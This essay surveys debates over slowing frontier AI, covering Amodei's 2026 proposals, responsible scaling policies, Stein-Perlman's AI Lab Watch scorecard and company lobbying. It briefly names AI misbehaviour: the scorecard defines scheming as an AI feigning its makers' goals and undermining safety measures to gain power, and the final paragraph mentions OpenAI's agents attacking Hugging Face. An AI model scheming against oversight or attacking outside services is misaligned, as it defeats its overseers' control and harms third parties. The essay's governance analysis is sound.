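In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law to slow it. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarised the five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally.
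- The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to the pressure on labs to keep pace with competitors. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment.

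Applying Stein-Perlman's 2023 verdicts to these proposals requires inference, and he might judge the proposals differently today. The July letter fits the verdicts easily. It doesn't reduce any lab's lead, and the tools it asks for would help leading labs slow down together in crunch time or help governments enforce a treaty.

Anthropic's delay resembles the scenario of one safety-conscious lab slowing alone, which Stein-Perlman called bad. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Stein-Perlman was objecting to slowing before crunch time, because a lab should save its lead for later. If crunch time has begun, a careful lab should now use its lead, and the delay looks sensible.

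Amodei's law is closest to "strong US regulation", since it would let training continue if models passed their tests. The condition on that verdict has become more pressing, because Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6–12 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a published model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. If Chinese labs kept to their previous pace, four months would use up roughly a third to two thirds of the American lead. But the delay would come while AI was doing much of the research, which is when Stein-Perlman thought extra time was most valuable. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would help protect the lead.

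Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thought a slowdown of many years was necessary, far longer than the American lead would allow. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

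This plan combines a pause of the kind Stein-Perlman rated "bad" with a treaty of the kind they rated "great", much as Greg_Colbourn had suggested. Its value depends mainly on how likely China is to agree. If China refused, the United States would have given up part of its lead for little benefit, although it would have learned that a deal was not possible.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much an extra year late in AI development would help. Amodei hoped for large gains from a year or two, while Lifland doubted that researchers were that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up their work. Mowshowitz quotes some anecdotal support for Amodei from a commenter called Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless but was shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. But faster research doesn't show that the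 hardest problems are close to being solved. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 60-day wait would add only about four months of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

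## Scrutiny of company commitments and conduct after 2023

On 19 September 2023, two days after Stein-Perlman's essay for the pause debate, Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published plan for when it will hold a model back. Stein-Perlman posted about it on the EA Forum the same day. Some supporters of RSPs saw them as a better kind of pause, one that starts only when tests show a need for it. Over the next two years, Stein-Perlman wrote mostly about whether anyone could rely on such policies and the companies that made them.

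### Pausing on a condition

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), adopting an RSP should ideally be good evidence that a developer will notice when further scaling is too dangerous and react properly. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the safeguards that a model with that capability would require. It then tests its models as they improve. If a model seems to have the capability and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

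In *The current state of RSPs*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described how this worked in Anthropic's October 2024 policy. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would test for this at least every six months. If a model might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it against most would-be thieves or pause training. It also had to make the model robust against persistent misuse or restrict its release.

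Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have in mind some condition for ending it, and should push companies to write that condition into their RSPs. He also argued that companies give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, and that governments could later turn the voluntary rules into law.

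Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, would have preferred a global pause backed by regulation if everyone had shared his worries. But he feared that campaigning for one would produce only a partial pause, and he thought people who disagree about the risk might still agree on which test results should stop a company. He also thought that RSPs would not be enough without regulation. An anonymous contributor to the pause debate favoured conditional pauses because they come later, when safety researchers have stronger models to study, a reason close to Stein-Perlman's.

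The obvious objection is that the company may never halt. It sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges its own safeguards, and it can rewrite the policy if a halt would be too damaging. A defender of FLI's letter pointed out that a company pausing alone still faces the competitive pressure that makes it scale. Another critic argued that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Government enforcement would ease the competitive pressure but wouldn't help if the tests miss the danger.

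### What Stein-Perlman thought of the policies

Stein-Perlman was excited about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in September 2023. They thought that having labs plan ahead and make commitments would be good for safety, help labs coordinate, and let outsiders predict what labs would do. Stein-Perlman also liked that the commitments were conditional, because even people who think the risk is very small should be able to agree on warning signs.

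This fits Stein-Perlman's conclusion earlier that month that a careful lab shouldn't slow down alone before crunch time. Under an RSP, a lab keeps going until test results give it a reason to stop, so it doesn't use up its lead early. But the fit isn't perfect, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon long before any lab is close to a critical system. A lab that stopped for that reason would use up its lead at what Stein-Perlman considered the wrong time.

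By November 2024 Stein-Perlman still found the idea appealing, and had never read a strong criticism of it that they thought was great, but believed "existing RSPs are inadequate". Companies could name dangerous capabilities in general terms, but designing good tests for them in advance, or working out which safeguards would be enough, had proved hard. Stein-Perlman used a thought experiment called the LeCun test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a sceptic of existential risk from AI. In it, another company adopts the same policy and puts someone in charge who thinks most safety concerns are nonsense. A good policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. Nobody knew how to write a policy that passed the test without being extremely conservative.

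One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned a dramatic speed-up in AI research, which the company defined as two years' worth of average growth in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a single year. Anthropic estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Despite the specific figure, applying the threshold still requires estimating how much compute a better algorithm is worth. Crossing the threshold required only the same protection against theft as crossing the weapons threshold. Anthropic had not yet written the next level of safeguards, which Stein-Perlman expected to matter much more.

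OpenAI's policy also included a halt, allowing further development of a model only if safeguards kept the remaining risk below "critical". Stein-Perlman found it unclear what this meant during training, because most of the safeguards OpenAI listed, such as refusing harmful requests, apply to models already in use. OpenAI also seemed legally required to share its models with Microsoft, which the policy didn't bind.

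Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Stein-Perlman called it "weak and unambitious" in the title of a post on 18 May. In November, Stein-Perlman explained that DeepMind had defined dangerous capabilities and several levels of safeguards but hadn't yet said which capabilities required which safeguards. DeepMind planned to decide once a model passed an early-warning test. Such a policy can't work as a conditional pause, because nobody can tell in advance what would make DeepMind stop.

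On 26 May 2024, Stein-Perlman published a post called *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, and the situation had not improved much by November. Outside testers could make it harder for a company to judge its own models too leniently, but Stein-Perlman found that they mostly lacked deep enough access to do good tests and had no advance permission to publish the results. Sometimes they didn't have time to finish before the release. DeepMind, for example, seemed to have given the UK's AI safety institute only a version with safety training and filters, which tells testers little about what the model could do without them. In December 2023, OpenAI had promised independent audits of its test results, but these did not seem to have happened.

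### What is left of the promise to halt

Anthropic has since weakened its promise. In the 2023 policy it accepted that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

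Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the company separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument resembles Stein-Perlman's 2023 objection to a careful lab slowing down alone.

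The two remaining commitments to delay both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that plausibly help to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
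- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

The commitment to delay while in the lead is very similar to what Stein-Perlman wanted from leading labs in crunch time. But neither commitment applies if two companies are equally advanced and both have poor safeguards. That may well be the most likely situation, since Amodei thinks the gaps between American companies are small. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is much weaker than a promise.

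Anthropic also clarified in July that it wouldn't count steady overall progress as a doubling, even if progress would be far slower without AI. So AI could do a large share of the research without triggering either commitment.

Karnofsky has since said that nobody intended RSPs as a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. That may be true of the people who designed them, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Anthropic's first policy. Anyone who took "pauses done right" literally would have expected a firmer commitment.

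Other companies have retreated as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July report in which FLI found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. FLI isn't a neutral judge, but Anthropic's own record of changes supports the finding about Anthropic.

The policy has improved in some ways. Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, and its rules let outside reviewers see these reports almost unredacted and publish their disagreements. These changes partly address Stein-Perlman's complaint about external evaluators. They make a bad decision easier to notice but don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

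### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman began publicly rating companies' safety practices on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described a website that listed what frontier labs should do for safety and evaluated what each lab was doing. Stein-Perlman ran the site alone, without funding, and was spending most of their time on it.

A commenter assumed that the site was meant to pressure labs, which would require public attention. Stein-Perlman replied that this had been part of the original plan, but they had realised a few weeks earlier that the site wouldn't get much attention. They launched it largely to find out from readers whether to continue and what its goals should be. Kyriacos suggested adding a simpler version that people would share. Stein-Perlman thought a scorecard designed for attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to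 score the labs and criteria less focused on existential risk. They expected someone else to make one soon. FLI's AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades, looks like that kind of project.

The launch post doesn't mention slowing AI, but Stein-Perlman's 2023 views on it had depended partly on how safe the leading labs were. He had little evidence about that at the time, and the site was a way to collect more.

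Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. The version of 13 July on AI Lab Watch (2025) covers seven companies in seven categories, weighted by their current importance for safety and by how much the criteria reveal. The three highest-scoring companies did as follows:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
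| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

"Scheming" means that an AI system pretends to share its makers' goals and undermines safety measures to gain power. Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1%.

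None of the category descriptions mentions pausing or slowing down. The closest category is planning, under which companies should prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. A company could do that by planning to slow down near the end, but also in other ways.

Anthropic, the best company, got about 21 of its 27 points from assessing risks and from doing and sharing safety research. It got only about 2.4 points from preventing scheming, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security, which together make up 45% of the weight. So it was much better at studying the danger than at preparing to contain it. The scores support Stein-Perlman's 2023 premise that the leading labs were safer than most others, but also suggest the leaders were far from safe.

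It is hard to say how far away, because the percentages have no natural meaning. One reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the new version, asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" either and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

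Public information also leaves out a lot. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter called Dan H said Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find objective, public criteria that would capture it.

Dan H also wanted OpenAI to get credit for promising 20% of its compute to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, for example, that amount would be only about 0.25% of what it had by 2027. Dan H replied that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that the team had too much compute. Both could be right, since the promised share would shrink as OpenAI's total compute grew.

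### Checking the companies' safety claims

In 2025 Stein-Perlman also looked at how companies justified releasing particular models, and on 9 June published the post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Eval reports present the results of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. If the reports don't support the companies' claims, outsiders can't tell whether a model has stayed below a threshold, and an RSP that depends on that threshold does little to reassure them.

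Companies then changed their argument for safety, according to the opening of an August post on safeguards by Stein-Perlman, which appears in Reletter's online listing of the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter. A company can show that a model is safe either because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because it is safe despite having them. Stein-Perlman wrote that companies had relied on the lack of capabilities until about three months earlier, but had now "started saying safeguards are load-bearing", meaning that the case for safety depended on them.

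This is what an RSP is supposed to do when a model gets close to a threshold. The company need not halt, since it can add safeguards and continue. The conditional pause therefore depends on how good the safeguards are and who judges them.

Stein-Perlman was especially worried about the theft of AI models. In another 2025 post, they wrote that companies planned to protect powerful AI only to level 3 or 4 on a security scale from the think tank RAND. Stein-Perlman considered this very inadequate and thought companies probably wouldn't keep even to those plans. In 2026, Anthropic still recommended roughly level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Poor security also undermines a slowdown late in AI development, because a lab can't use its lead to slow down if a rival has stolen its model.

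Stein-Perlman criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, most harshly. In the summer of 2025, xAI published its risk management framework and its first model card, which describes a model and how its developer tested it. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful" in a post on LessWrong. When they republished the post in the newsletter a week later, they noted that Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, that they had heard no disagreement and that xAI had not replied. In a later version of the scorecard, xAI scored 6% for risk assessment, up from 1% in July.

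### Regulation and the move to philanthropy

Stein-Perlman called strong American regulation good in 2023, and it is the natural alternative if companies' own promises are weak. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, Stein-Perlman wrote that strong regulation "is not on the table" and that all the American frontier companies opposed it to varying degrees. This was a judgement about what was politically possible and doesn't show that Stein-Perlman had stopped wanting such regulation.

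The post described how companies had responded to weaker laws. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and was neutral on the final version. In 2025, Anthropic supported a lighter California bill, SB 53, which OpenAI opposed. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's policy recommendations were better than other companies' but that it basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency. Just over a year later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that could block training.

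Stein-Perlman's own impression was that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar New York bill, were too weak to make much difference. But experts they trusted were more optimistic, so Stein-Perlman concluded that the bills would be substantially good, while admitting that they didn't really understand why. Because this conclusion deferred to the experts, it is weak evidence of Stein-Perlman's independent judgment of the bills.

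That same month Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch. The notice on the site gives no reason and leaves open whether they may return to it or hand it to someone else. They then wrote on the EA Forum about how political donations can affect a person's career (October) and about taxes on donations (December). Their profile there described their work as "researching donation opportunities", which has since become prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy.

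In a comment on their LessWrong profile in 2026, Stein-Perlman apparently wrote that betting on big AI companies has a negligible effect on how fast AI advances. This matters to donors who want to profit from AI without speeding it up. The profile mixes Stein-Perlman's words with passages they are answering, so it isn't always clear who wrote what.

Stein-Perlman also seems to have written a comment replying to someone who wanted the whole alignment community to stop and admit that it wasn't ready. The commenter agrees about some projects but defends the field as a whole, arguing that even producing one unit of capabilities research for each unit of safety research would be better than the status quo. On this view, some acceleration is acceptable if it comes with enough safety work.

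According to a longer passage on the profile, public disclosures after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face probably helped the cause of an AI pause more than direct campaigning had. But the passage begins with "Posting for a friend", so, like the FLI letter, it isn't evidence of Stein-Perlman's own view.
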